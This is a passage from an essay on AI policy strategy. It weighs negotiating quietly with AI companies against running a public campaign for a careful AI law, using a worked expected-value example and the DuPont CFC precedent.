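For example, suppose negotiation has a 10% chance of producing a careful law, which would do 100 units of good. A public campaign has a 50% chance of producing a law, and that law has a 40% chance of being careful. If a bad law does h units of harm, the campaign is worth 20 − 0.3h, compared with 10 for negotiation. The campaign is better if a bad law does less than about 33 units of harm, a third as much as a careful law does good. If negotiation instead has a 30% chance of success, the campaign is better only if the "bad" law does more than about 33 units of good.

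People who trust companies to negotiate will favor working quietly, as will people who think a flawed law could make AI more dangerous. Those who think companies will never accept costly rules will favor a public campaign. A higher estimate of the danger from AI also strengthens the case for campaigning if a flawed law would only waste money, because the waste matters less compared with a catastrophe. It gives no such reason to accept a law that would make the catastrophe itself more likely.

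The threat of a public campaign can improve the terms of a negotiation, although the calculation treats the two as alternatives. Leicht wants companies to compromise for fear of something worse if public anger grows. DuPont accepted international limits on CFCs partly for a similar reason. AI companies have less to fear from a hostile public if attention produces only local bans on buildings and no law that applies to the companies themselves. Campaigners who want a negotiated agreement on loss of control may therefore need to show that they could win a public fight about it, even if they would rather avoid one.
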